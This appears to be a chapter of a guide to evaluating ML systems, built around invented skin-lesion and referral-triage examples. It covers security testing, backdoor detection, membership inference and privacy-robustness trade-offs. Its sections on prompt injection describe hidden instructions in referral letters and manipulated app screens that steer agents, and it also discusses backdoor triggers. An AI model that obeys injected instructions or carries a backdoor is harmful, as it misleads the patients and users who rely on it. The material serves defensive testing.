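| Version of the prompt | Correct | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 264 (88%) | – |
| Original, run again | 263 (88%) | 9 (3%) |
| Reworded instruction, worst of five | 249 (83%) | 36 (12%) |
| Letter laid out as a list | 261 (87%) | 24 (8%) |
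| Letter in Turkish | 231 (77%) | 57 (19%) |

The repeated run shows how much the answers vary when nothing changes, and the other rows are hard to interpret without it. The list layout changes the level of urgency for 24 patients, but accuracy hardly changes because the new errors and the new right answers almost cancel out. The hospital should record both columns. It should also report the range over all five wordings, since a single figure may come from the wording that happened to work best.

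Some apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. A new wording may produce longer answers without changing any decision, and a scorer that accepts only the word "urgent" will mark "This referral is urgent" as wrong. Translation mistakes can also look like sensitivity, so a bilingual clinician should check the Turkish letters.

Adding text can cause more errors than rewording it. Marijan and Gotlieb cite a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang on a standard reading test, in which inserting misleading sentences cut the models' score from 75% to 36%. Current language models are far better at reading comprehension, so the figures are out of date, but the test design still works. The hospital could add a true but irrelevant sentence about another patient's emergency to each letter and count how many answers change. If the added text contains instructions for the model, this becomes a prompt injection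 test and belongs with the security checks.

### What an auditor needs in writing

A result such as "robust to blur" gives an auditor little to examine. Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from a review of 74 studies, then had 128 practitioners rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and the practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, covering models, data and services from outside suppliers. However, only 8% of those invited replied, and it is easy to agree with sensible requirements in a survey. Nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits.

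They are useful as a list of what to state, though. An invented claim about version B might look like this:

```
claim:            at least 88% correct under blur
system boundary:  classifier B and its resizing step, not the camera
intended use:     clinic photographs of single lesions, read by a doctor
disturbance:      blur, radius 1 and 2 pixels, applied after resizing
exclusions:       other disturbances, deliberate attacks, nails, scalp
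measure:          share correct, lesion-test version 12, 5,000 photographs
acceptance rule:  the lower of the two results must reach 88%
tool:             release 2.4.1, seed 1234
limitations:      simulated blur only
repeat when:      the model, the resizing code or a camera changes
```

Version B meets this claim, with 89.6% accuracy at a blur radius of 2 pixels. But according to the team's decision record, the worst camera in use produces a blur of 4 pixels, and B's accuracy at that radius is only 83%. An auditor who reads both documents can ask why the claim stops at 2 pixels and whether the clinic with that camera should keep version A.

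## Security checks: protecting the pipeline and testing the model against attackers

The invented skin-lesion team begins its security checks by writing a threat model. Some people can change the data, the code or the model before release, while others can only send photographs to the finished classifier. OpenSSF's *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, goes through the pipeline stage by stage and lists the attacks that are possible at each one. Suppose that version B's training started from a general image model on a public hub. A short threat model might then look like this:

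| Who | What they can reach | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic employee with an upload account | New photographs and their labels | Add pictures that teach the model a hidden rule |
| Team member, or a thief with that person's password | Code, settings, stored model files | Change the mix of training data, or swap the approved file before release |
| Publisher of a software package or of the starting model | Whatever the job that loads it can reach | Steal data and passwords, or falsify results |
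| User of the released classifier | Its answers to any photograph | Learn who was in the training data, copy the model, or provoke a wrong diagnosis |

The wrong diagnosis brings in adversarial examples, which the team already tests with its robustness checks.

An attack by a team member can be hard to notice because nothing in it looks invalid. In one of OpenSSF's scenarios, an insider edits the file that sets how much training data comes from each source, to shift the split from 50/50 to 70/30 in favour of the less carefully curated source. Every record is acceptable by itself, so the data checks pass. Requiring a second person to approve changes to settings would probably protect against this better than any scanner.

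### Packages and passwords

A dependency scanner compares the names and versions of the pipeline's software packages with a public list of known flaws. It takes seconds, so it can run on every change. It finds only flaws that somebody has reported, so it misses a package that an attacker tampered with yesterday. It also usually cannot determine whether the pipeline calls the faulty function, so many of its alerts don't matter.

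Attackers can also publish a package under a name that resembles one of the team's internal packages and wait for the build system to download it by mistake. Pinning each package to a hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, prevents that swap, but it does not help if the package was already malicious when the team pinned it.

A secret scanner searches code and notebooks for text that looks like a password or an access key. Notebooks often leak keys because they store outputs next to the code, so a key that someone printed once may remain in the file. When the scanner finds a key, the team has to replace it, because deleting the line leaves the key in the version history. A scan without findings shows only that no text matched the scanner's patterns.

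### Model files that can run code

Some model file formats contain instructions as well as numbers. Pickle, a standard Python format, stores the steps for rebuilding an object, and those steps can call other functions on the computer. Loading a malicious pickle file can therefore start an attacker's program before the model makes any predictions. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created on the Hugging Face model hub between July 2025 and June 2026 and found that 9.3% still used pickle.

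Safetensors and GGUF are safer formats because they store the weights purely as data, so a team should get the model in one of them if it can. This only removes the danger of code hidden in the file. A backdoor survives the conversion because it consists of ordinary weights.

If only a pickle file is available, the team can scan it before loading it. Most scanners read the file's instructions without running them and look for functions on a list. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) compared four such scanners with their own tool, ModelShield, which loads and runs the model while recording its requests to the operating system. They tested the tools on a published set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files, and then on 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found on Hugging Face in spring 2026.

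| Scanner | Flagged of 84 malicious files | Flagged of 252 harmless files | Flagged of 41 malicious hub models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) | 12 (29%) |
| PickleScan | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) | 23 (56%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) | 38 (93%) |
| Fickling | 2 (2%) | 252 (100%) | 33 (80%) |
| ModelShield | 47 (56%) | 0 | 41 (100%) |

ModelScan's fall from 89% to 29% is the most useful result for a team that relies on it. Its list of dangerous functions covers much of the published set, but many of the newer hub models used functions not on the list or file types the scanner could not unpack. One of the 41 models, downloaded 108 times in three days, gave the attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it.

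ModelShield's 100% detection rate means little because the 41 models are the ones it found. Ali and Case also ran all the other scanners on a sample of 10,000 hub models, which gives a fairer figure. Those scanners raised 565 alarms, and manual inspection confirmed eight malicious models, of which ModelShield had caught five. Its 56% detection rate on the published set is harder to judge because, of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, for example by printing a message, and most of the others could not run properly on the test machine. A team would still want to reject a model if somebody had added code to it that prints a message, so it also needs a scanner that reads the file.

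Qin and colleagues tested three of the same scanners on 92 malicious and 959 harmless files. ModelScan could scan only 79% of the files and missed 8.4% of the malicious ones among those it scanned. PickleScan missed none but flagged 28.7% of the harmless files. Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless files and missed 1.2% of the malicious ones, which is very different from the 2 out of 84 in the table. The two test sets share 83 malicious files, so the difference must come mostly from how the researchers ran Fickling or read its output. A tool that flags nearly every harmless file in its default settings is no use as a gate with those settings.

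Scanners that rely on a list of function names raise false alarms because rebuilding a harmless model often requires the same functions as rebuilding a malicious one. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found all of them harmless. Their own scanner, DITTO, simulates the loading steps and uses a language model to judge the purpose of suspicious ones. It caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, but with a different language model it missed 24 of the 92. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but one test is not much evidence.

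A scanner may label a file safe without being able to read it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes malicious test files that were marked "Safe" on Hugging Face, although none of the hub's scanners supported their format. The team's pipeline should record such a scan as "not run" and hold the file back.

### Signatures and records of origin

To sign version B, the release job computes the file's hash and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the file has not changed since the private key's holder signed it. OpenSSF recommends Sigstore for signing models, and notes that signing helps only if somebody verifies the signature and checks that it came from the right signer. The clinics' server should therefore refuse to load a file that fails either check. That would stop an insider who swaps the approved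 file just before release, unless they can also use the signing key.

A valid signature does not show that a model is harmless. If a clinic employee has poisoned the training photographs, the pipeline will train a backdoored model and give it a valid signature.

A provenance record identifies the job that built a file and the code and data the job used. The team's metadata store already holds these details, but anyone who can edit the store can change them. A signed record makes such changes detectable. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of protection for these records. Provenance cannot establish that the data were good. It is most useful after something has gone wrong. For example, if the team learns that someone stole a clinic's upload password in March, it can look up which models were trained on photographs from that account.

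A bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. When a flaw in an image library becomes public, the team can search its lists instead of inspecting every machine. A list's accuracy depends on the tool that compiled it, and the list does not show whether any component is safe. OpenSSF finds that most existing supply-chain tools handle software libraries much better than model weights or the origin of training data.

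### Poisoned photographs

Suppose the clinic employee adds 50 photographs to the training set of 40,000. Each shows a suspicious lesion with a small green sticker beside it and is labelled benign. Version B may learn to classify lesions with a green sticker as benign, but its accuracy on the test set won't change because no test photograph has a sticker.

The team could ask a dermatologist to check the labels of 500 randomly chosen training photographs. The chance that this sample contains at least one of the 50 is

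$$1-\left(1-\frac{500}{40{,}000}\right)^{50}\approx 47\%$$

so the check would miss the attack more than half the time. If the team samples by source instead, and the employee's account uploaded only 200 photographs, a check of 50 of them is almost certain to include a poisoned one. The cost falls to a tenth because the threat model identified who could add data. The check would still fail if an attacker's photographs had correct labels and influenced the model in some other way.

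### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

A team that downloads a model usually cannot inspect its training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded work on this problem from 2020 in a programme called TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

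Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the model's parameters. Researchers train many models with and without backdoors, compute summary figures from their weights, such as averages and norms, and train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. This is fast and needs no photographs. It works best on small models for which such a collection exists, and much less well on large ones. A large network with a simple task has many spare parameters, so a backdoor can leave little trace in them.

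Trigger inversion searches for the trigger. It resembles the search for an adversarial example, except that the same change has to work on many photographs. In a common form, the tool takes photographs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of suspicious lesions and looks for one small change $\delta$ that makes the model $f$ call all of them benign:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L\bigl(f(x_i+\delta),\text{benign}\bigr)+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert$$

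The loss $\mathcal L$ is small when the model outputs "benign", and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large change. Suppose the search finds a patch that covers 0.5% of the picture and works on 96% of the photographs, while three models that the team trained on carefully checked data need a patch of at least 6%. Version B then probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew larger, but it needs far more computation than weight analysis.

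The programme tested detectors on models the detectors' developers had never seen. It eventually scored them by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. An earlier scoring rule had penalised detectors for inaccurate probabilities even when they could tell backdoored models from clean ones. The change was fair to the developers, but a team with a single candidate model also needs a threshold for deciding whether to treat it as backdoored, which good ranking performance does not provide.

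Detectors' performance depended heavily on which models they were tested on, so a single detection rate for the whole programme would mean little. In one experiment, the evaluators tested detectors from three successive rounds of image-classification models on the other rounds' models. Several detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although one group's later entries did better across rounds. A published detection rate therefore applies to models like the ones tested, and the skin-lesion team would have to test the detector on its own kind of network.

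Some models have weaknesses that work like a backdoor even though nobody planted them. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and trace them to shortcuts in the training data. Version B's response to a pasted ruler is an example, and a trigger search might find it too. The search cannot show whether someone put the weakness there on purpose, but that hardly matters for the release decision, because the clinics would get wrong answers either way.

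Removing a backdoor is harder than finding it. The programme measured removal with a score called fidelity, the share of the trigger's success that a method eliminates multiplied by the share of normal performance that it preserves. If a repair cut the sticker's success from 95% to 19% and version B's accuracy from 92% to 88%, fidelity would be $0.80\times0.96$, or about 0.77. In a round on language models in late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52. That average overstates how well it removed backdoors, because it includes clean models, which score close to 1 if the method leaves them alone. After the best entry's repair, the attacks still worked about 66% of the time. The team should discard a model with a suspected backdoor and train a new one from checked data.

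Backdoors are also hardest to detect in language models. A trigger can be a topic or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase, so there is no small set of candidates to search. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest models.

### Membership inference

An attacker who has a photograph of a patient's lesion might want to find out whether it was in version B's training data, because that would reveal that the patient had attended one of the clinics. This attack works because models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones. In the simplest form of the attack, the attacker computes the model's loss on the photograph and flags it as a training example if the loss is unusually low. A stronger attack also trains comparison models without that photograph. If their loss on it is also low, version B's low loss is not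 evidence that the photograph was in its training data.

The team runs such an attack on 10,000 photographs from the training set and 10,000 that it kept out. These are the invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 120 | 9,880 |
| Non-members | 10 | 9,990 |

The attack finds 1.2% of the members and correctly clears 99.9% of the non-members. It flags members at 12 times the rate at which it flags non-members, and 120 of the 130 patient photographs it flagged were in the training data. Balanced accuracy, the average of 1.2% and 99.9%, is only 50.55%. Guessing gives 50%, so a report with only this number would suggest that the model leaks almost nothing.

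The team should therefore report how many members the attack finds at a fixed, low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%, along with the uncertainty. With only ten false alarms, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 23, so a small difference between versions A and B on this measure would not be meaningful.

The choice of non-members can spoil the test. If the members come from older cameras and the non-members from a new one, the attack may only be telling the cameras apart. The team should split the photographs at random before training and keep all pictures of one patient in the same group. A classifier that returns only "benign" or "suspicious" reveals less to an attacker than one that returns probabilities, so the team should attack the version that the clinics will use. As with adversarial attacks, the failure of a weak attack is poor evidence that the model is safe.

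### Copying the model

In model extraction, an attacker sends many inputs to a model and trains a copy on the answers. The copy has commercial value, and the attacker can use its gradients to create adversarial examples for the original.

To test for this, the team plays the attacker with a limited number of queries. Suppose it sends 20,000 public skin photographs to version B and trains a copy on B's answers, and the copy agrees with B on 93% of new photographs. A model trained on the same photographs with their published labels agrees with B on 88%, because both are usually right, so the queries gained the attacker five percentage points. The team should also measure agreement on the photographs that B gets wrong, where a copy can match only if it has learned B's particular mistakes.

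The result holds for 20,000 queries and is only weak evidence about an attacker who can send two million. Limiting queries per account slows the attack, but an attacker with many accounts can get around the limit. The team should also check for the simpler attack in one of OpenSSF's examples, where the attacker takes the model file directly from a badly protected server.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and may confuse the two. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in a letter, web page or other material the model is given, and the model follows them instead of its user's. The risk grows when the model is part of an agent, a system that can also take actions such as sending messages or making bookings.

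Suppose the hospital that sorts referral letters also lets its model book appointments. It tests 200 non-urgent letters containing a hidden instruction to treat the patient as urgent. In 60 cases, the model's answer repeats or discusses the instruction. In 24, it tries to book an urgent slot, but the booking system accepts only six of these bookings. The attack success rate could be 30%, 12% or 3%, depending on which outcome counts as success. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting these outcomes separately as model compromise, agent compromise and system impact. They found that existing benchmarks use "attack success rate" for very different events. The hospital should record all three numbers, along with how many of the same letters lead to an urgent booking without the hidden instruction.

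An injection can improve a benchmark score. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that choose a product or hotel in phone apps. The researchers altered only what an ordinary seller could, such as a title or picture, and compared each altered screen with the original. On screens from seven commercial apps, the share of tasks in which the agent made a choice rose from 42.0% to 72.4%, but 45.8% of the injections steered the agent to an attacker's item that it had not chosen on the original screen. The agents compared fewer options and decided sooner, so an evaluation that counted completed tasks would have shown an improvement.

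For ethical reasons, the researchers edited screenshots instead of uploading anything to the real shops, so the commercial results concern one decision on a fixed screen. The researchers used three simulated apps to study longer interactions. The usual defences, such as detectors, image processing and reminders in the prompt, did not help reliably. Detectors missed many of the less conspicuous injections, and image processing sometimes made the attack more successful.

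Any test of a defence also has to measure how well the agent does its ordinary tasks, because an agent that ignored all outside text would be immune to prompt injection but unable to read letters. AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks that Baek and colleagues reviewed, therefore combines 97 ordinary tasks with 629 security cases.

### Whether anyone can repeat these tests

Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that attacked agents and 11 benchmarks, ten of which came from those same studies. Only seven of the 22 studies tested a defence. Sixteen tested a single agent, so a hospital with several cooperating agents would find few comparable results among them.

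All 22 studies had published code, attack texts, test cases or similar material, because that was a condition for inclusion. Others may still be unable to reproduce their results. Baek and colleagues inspected the published material but did not rerun the experiments. They point out that a study may depend on a commercial model that its provider has since changed, or on an outside service that now behaves differently. Studies that published nothing are presumably even harder to reproduce.

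Agents also need a fuller record than classifiers. The same model with the same prompt can act differently if its memory holds something else at the start or if a tool returns another answer. For the hospital's test, the record could include these fields, with invented values:

```
model:        provider's exact version name, all settings
prompts:      standing instructions, hash 31fe...; injections, version 3
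tools:        calendar 1.8 (may write), letter archive 2.2 (may read)
start state:  empty memory, calendar snapshot 14
runs:         200 letters, 5 runs each, with and without injection
trace:        every message, tool call and tool answer
success:      urgent slot present in the calendar after the run
```

A later reader can at least use the stored traces to count the successes again under a different definition, even if the provider has withdrawn the model.

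### The evaluation tools as a target

An attacker who gained control of an evaluation job could do a lot of damage. The job reads the model and the patients' photographs, often holds keys to the model registry, and opens files that nobody has approved yet, and its results determine whether a gate opens. OpenSSF describes a compromised plotting package that draws its charts correctly while copying training data to an outsider. A compromised robustness toolbox or file scanner could do the same.

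OpenSSF advises teams to use tools from approved sources, keep them updated and give each one only the access it needs. For the skin-lesion team, that could mean splitting the work into separate jobs:

| Job | May read | May write | Must not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a downloaded model file | That file | Its scan result | Patient photographs, passwords, internet access |
| Evaluate version B | Version B, the test photographs | Its own results | The signing key, write access to test data or registry |
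| Sign and release | Version B, the stored results | The registry | Third-party evaluation code |

ModelShield needs the tightest limits because it deliberately runs suspicious files. DITTO does not run them, but by default it sends extracts from them to a language model on another company's servers, which a team with a confidential model may not be able to allow.

An attacker with write access to the test data can make a bad model pass by changing the test. The team should store the test set's hash where the evaluation job cannot alter it and check the test set against it before each run.

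Pinning an evaluation tool also keeps out security fixes. The team can delay routine updates by a few days to give other users time to notice tampering. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the team can install the fix at once.

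## How improving one property changes the others

A membership attack on the invented team's version B finds 1.2% of its training photographs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and invisible pixel changes cut its accuracy from 92% to 60%. Suppose one engineer retrains B to withstand pixel changes, and the new version passes the robustness check. A colleague retrains B with a method that protects individual training records, and that version passes the membership check. The team then trains a third model with both methods and releases it to the clinics without testing it, although the two passing results apply only to the earlier versions.

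Training methods rarely change only one property, so the team has to rerun every check on the final model file, including those that earlier versions passed easily.

### Adversarial training and membership inference

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether adversarial training makes it easier to identify which records a model was trained on. In one experiment, they trained a large classifier on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and allowed pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255. Their membership attacks relied mainly on the model's confidence in the correct class, for either the original image or an attacked copy. Half the test cases came from the training set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column gives the result of the better of the two attacks they ran on each model.

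| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy after pixel attack | Accuracy of membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 87.3% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
| Adversarial, distributional | 90.1% | 25.9% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial, difference-based | 88.0% | 46.5% | 67.1% |

The model trained with PGD still classified 96% of its training images correctly after an attack, but only 47% of new images. It had learned to give stable predictions when its training images were altered, but this carried over poorly to other images. An attacker can therefore guess whether a photograph was in the training data by altering it and checking whether the model's confidence stays high.

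The difference-based method penalises changes in the model's output between an image and its attacked copy. It kept about the same accuracy under attack as PGD training and leaked less private information. A team that needs robustness can therefore try defences other than PGD training before accepting weaker privacy.

All six defences that Song and colleagues tested increased the risk, though sometimes only slightly. On pictures of clothing, the difference-based method raised the attack's accuracy from 57.1% to 58.8%. The researchers chose the threshold that suited the attacker best and reported average accuracy, so their figures don't show how many members an attacker could identify with few false alarms.

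Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, argues that the conflict is not inevitable. A simple membership attack depends on the loss gap, the difference between a model's average loss on new records $(x^*,y^*)$ and on training records $(x,y)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(x^*),y^*)-\ell(f(x),y)\bigr]$$

For a linear classifier on artificial data, Hayes proved that adversarial training can widen or narrow this gap, depending on the size of the permitted changes and the number of training examples. The preprint, marked as ongoing work, reports the same dependence on CIFAR-10. But in one of its CIFAR-10 comparisons, the adversarially trained models always leaked more than the ordinary one, so the team should expect a leak until it has tested for one. If it finds one, it can try a smaller limit on the changes, more photographs or stopping the training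 earlier. Hayes cites work by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which early stopping reduced this kind of overfitting.

### Explanations that reveal training data

The team restricts access to its attribution maps. If the clinics asked to see a map with every diagnosis and the team agreed, anyone with an account would receive thousands of extra numbers about how the model responds to a photograph.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether gradient-based feature attributions reveal if a record was in the training set. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records. Far from the boundary, small changes to the input hardly affect the score, so the gradients are small. Their attack therefore flags a record as a member of the training set when the variance of its attributions $\phi(x)$ across features is at or below a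 threshold $\tau$, or $\mathrm{Var}(\phi(x))\le\tau$.

They ran this attack 100 times on each of six datasets. It beat guessing on shopping records with 600 features and on hospital stays with 6,170. Both models had overfitted. The shopping model was 100% accurate on training data and 75% accurate on new data, while the hospital model's accuracy fell from 98% to 52%. The attack failed on two image collections, where the gradients differed too much from image to image, and on two tables with few features.

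An attacker who already knew the model's loss on a record learned nothing new from explanations. Explanations matter more when a service otherwise returns only a label. A team that hides version B's probabilities to make membership inference harder could undo some of that protection by adding maps.

Attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues suspect the attacks failed because both methods query the model on unnatural inputs, where its behaviour reflects little of what it memorised. If so, these methods protect privacy partly by explaining the model less well.

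Some explanations show the user the training records that most influenced a prediction, which leaks far more of the training data. Shokri and colleagues repeatedly queried such a system and recovered 1,790 of its 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. On two tables of 2,000 records with about 100 features each, they recovered only 4% to 5% of the records.

Unusual records were often the most exposed. When the researchers submitted a training image of a dog or fish, the top explanation was that same image in 16% of cases. For images with birds, which made up 0.6% of the collection, the figure was 64%. In the hospital data, it was 33% overall and 61% for children under ten. The census data did not follow this pattern, as almost nobody under 20 was exposed.

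*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 explanation methods on three image collections. The usual attack found between 0.07% and 0.52% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, where guessing would find 0.1%. The results were much stronger when the researchers trained the attack on some of the model's own training images and kept the best of 20 random seeds. This is a reasonable way for a team to look for the worst case, but few outsiders would have those images.

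Ben Hmida and colleagues also tested defences such as capping extreme attributions, deleting weak ones and adding noise. These cut the leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced the explanations' usefulness by less than 3.3% on average. But the study measured usefulness by how stable the attribution maps were under small input changes. A map can be stable without being faithful, so the team would have to repeat its deletion test on the altered maps.

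Saliency maps can also compromise the privacy of the patient whose photograph was analyzed. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, researchers have used these maps to reconstruct a model's input images. The team should store its maps as carefully as it stores the photographs.

### The cost of privacy noise

Differential privacy limits how much one training record can influence the result. For any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models, a training procedure $M$ must satisfy

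$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta$$

Smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger protection. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the limit on pixel changes.) The usual procedure, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each training example, shortens any gradient above a fixed length, and adds random noise before updating the model.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed what this can do to small groups. They trained a small neural network on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, but kept only 500 of the 5,851 eights. With $\epsilon=6.23$, they got these results:

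| Training method | Accuracy on the digit 2 | Accuracy on the digit 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| Private | 98% | 77% |

A batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights, so the network depended heavily on each one. At the start of ordinary training, the average gradient for the eights had a length of about 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. Limiting gradients to a length of 1 reduces a gradient of length 12 to a twelfth of its strength and one of length 3 to a third. The rare examples lose most of their influence, and the added noise hides much of the rest. Shortening the gradients without adding noise still gave 93% accuracy on the eights, so most of the drop in accuracy came from combining the two.

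Small groups do not always lose the most accuracy. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test on photographs of plants and animals, the model remained accurate on reptiles, a fairly small class. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that men lost more accuracy than women in one experiment, although the ordinary model was already less accurate for women. In another of its tests, however, accuracy fell by 68 percentage points on the underrepresented class and by 7 on well-represented ones. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives three causes for a simple type of network: how strong each group's features are, how much the procedure shortens the group's gradients, and how many examples the group has. The team therefore cannot predict which clinic will lose accuracy from the number of photographs alone, and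 has to measure the loss for each clinic.

Narrowing the gap between groups can lower overall accuracy. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) adds importance sampling, which changes how often private training uses each group's examples. This narrows the gap at the same privacy level, but on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, overall accuracy was about eight points lower than with ordinary private training.

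### How robust training alters attributions

A linear classifier shows why adversarial training changes what a model relies on. With a simple linear loss and changes of up to $\epsilon$ per feature, it minimises

$$-\sum_j w_j a_j+\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is the average evidence that the feature gives for the right answer. The second term is the most that an attack can take off the margin. A feature is worth using only if $|a_j|$ is larger than $\epsilon$.

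Suppose that the lesion's edge gives a signal of 0.30, fine skin texture gives 0.05 and the ruler gives 0.40, and that training cannot raise any weight above 1. After ordinary training, the model uses all three features, and the ruler gets 53% of the attribution. After adversarial training with $\epsilon=0.1$, the model no longer uses the texture. The attribution map becomes cleaner, but the ruler's share rises to 57%. The model still uses the ruler because a small pixel change cannot hide it.

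The evidence on neural networks is mixed. Citing earlier studies, Cresswell (2025) reports in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that people often find the features of adversarially trained image classifiers easier to interpret, but that the same training can make explanations less faithful for other kinds of data. The paper gives no figures for either effect, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for increased leakage. A clearer map would not show that version B has stopped using the ruler, so the team should repeat the pasted-ruler test.

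### Four model types on eight datasets

Most of these experiments measured one or two properties. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021) measured all five on the same models. It compared logistic regression, a small neural network, and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting. The eight datasets were tables about people, ranging in size from 303 heart patients to 1.1 million mortgage applications.

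The researchers measured fairness by disparate impact, the rate of favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group divided by the rate for the other group. For explainability, they tested on 50 records whether the features that LIME ranked highly affected the model's confidence. For adversarial robustness, they measured on 20 records how large a change an attack needed. They tested robustness to new data on a part of each dataset held out of training, such as data from another region, except for the heart dataset, which was too small.

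No model type was best at everything:

- Gradient boosting had the best accuracy on seven of the eight datasets and withstood attacks well, but its explanations were often among the least faithful.
- Logistic regression usually had the most faithful explanations and was easier to attack.
- The neural network was often worst on both.
- Random forests were rarely the best but did well on most measures.

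Fairness depended on the combination of model and data. On the mortgage applications, disparate impact (where 1 means equal rates between groups) was 0.25 for logistic regression and 0.95 for gradient boosting.

Singh and colleagues then reduced bias by weighting some training records more heavily than others, and repeated every measurement. Fairness improved substantially. Accuracy fell a little for the tree-based models and often more for the neural network, whose explanations also tended to become less faithful. Resistance to attack usually fell, sometimes markedly, but rose in a few cases. New data also reduced resistance to attack and fairness, and cut accuracy by 10% to 15% on some datasets.

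The study shows that a fairness fix can weaken security even when nobody changes anything related to attacks. However, it reports most results as graphs without exact values and measures robustness on only 20 records. Its printed formula for balanced accuracy is also unusual, because it averages the shares of positive and negative predictions that are correct, instead of the shares of actual positive and negative cases that the model identifies. The study tested only reweighting, so it cannot show what happens when a team combines two fixes.

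### How common harmful interactions are

Cresswell argues that harmful interactions between properties are the norm. Cresswell considers fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification (reporting how sure a model is), and looks for harm in both directions within each of the ten pairs, which makes 20 cases. For example, a fairness guarantee can make uncertainty reports less useful. A classifier could answer "benign or suspicious" when it is unsure. If the team promises every clinic that 95% of answers will include the right diagnosis, the classifier may have to give this double answer more often at a clinic with poor cameras, and doctors there get less help.

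Cresswell found a harmful example in all 20 cases while considering only a few methods for each property, and reasons that this would be unlikely if such interactions were rare. This is good evidence that no pair of properties is safe to ignore. It does not establish how often harm occurs, because Cresswell deliberately searched for harmful examples and acknowledges that there are positive ones. Estimating the frequency would require choosing methods without knowing their side effects and then measuring all of those effects. Some of the 20 cases are also not side effects of training. For example, a fairness test needs sensitive data, such as people's age or race, which someone could steal.

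The same change can help or harm, depending on the circumstances:

| Change | Harmful effect | Helpful effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Easier membership inference in tests by Song and colleagues | Less leakage in some settings that Hayes analysed; often clearer features in images |
| Training for fairness | Easier membership inference if the attack takes groups into account, according to Cresswell | Better protection against standard membership attacks |
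| Reweighting to reduce bias | Usually less resistance to attack in tests by Singh and colleagues | More resistance in a few cases |

Cresswell advises practitioners to measure every relevant property after each change, and to decide beforehand which ones matter most.

### Testing two changes together

The smallest experiment that can detect an interaction between two changes needs four training recipes: the original, each change alone, and both together. The invented team trains each recipe with the same five random seeds and the same data split, which gives 20 models, and runs all its checks on every one. These are the average accuracies, all invented:

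| | Without private training | With private training |
|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training | 92% | 90% |
| With adversarial training | 89% | 82% |

Adversarial training alone costs three points and private training alone costs two. If the costs simply added up, the combination would reach 87%. It reaches 82%, so the interaction is

$$82-89-90+92=-5\text{ points}$$

Repeating the calculation for every check gives the full picture:

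| Check | Neither | Adversarial only | Private only | Both | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 89% | 90% | 82% | −5 |
| Accuracy at the smallest clinic | 90% | 86% | 81% | 67% | −10 |
| Accuracy after pixel attack | 60% | 78% | 57% | 66% | −9 |
| Members found at 0.1% false alarms | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | −2.7 |
| Answers changed by a pasted ruler | 30% | 38% | 29% | 36% | −1 |

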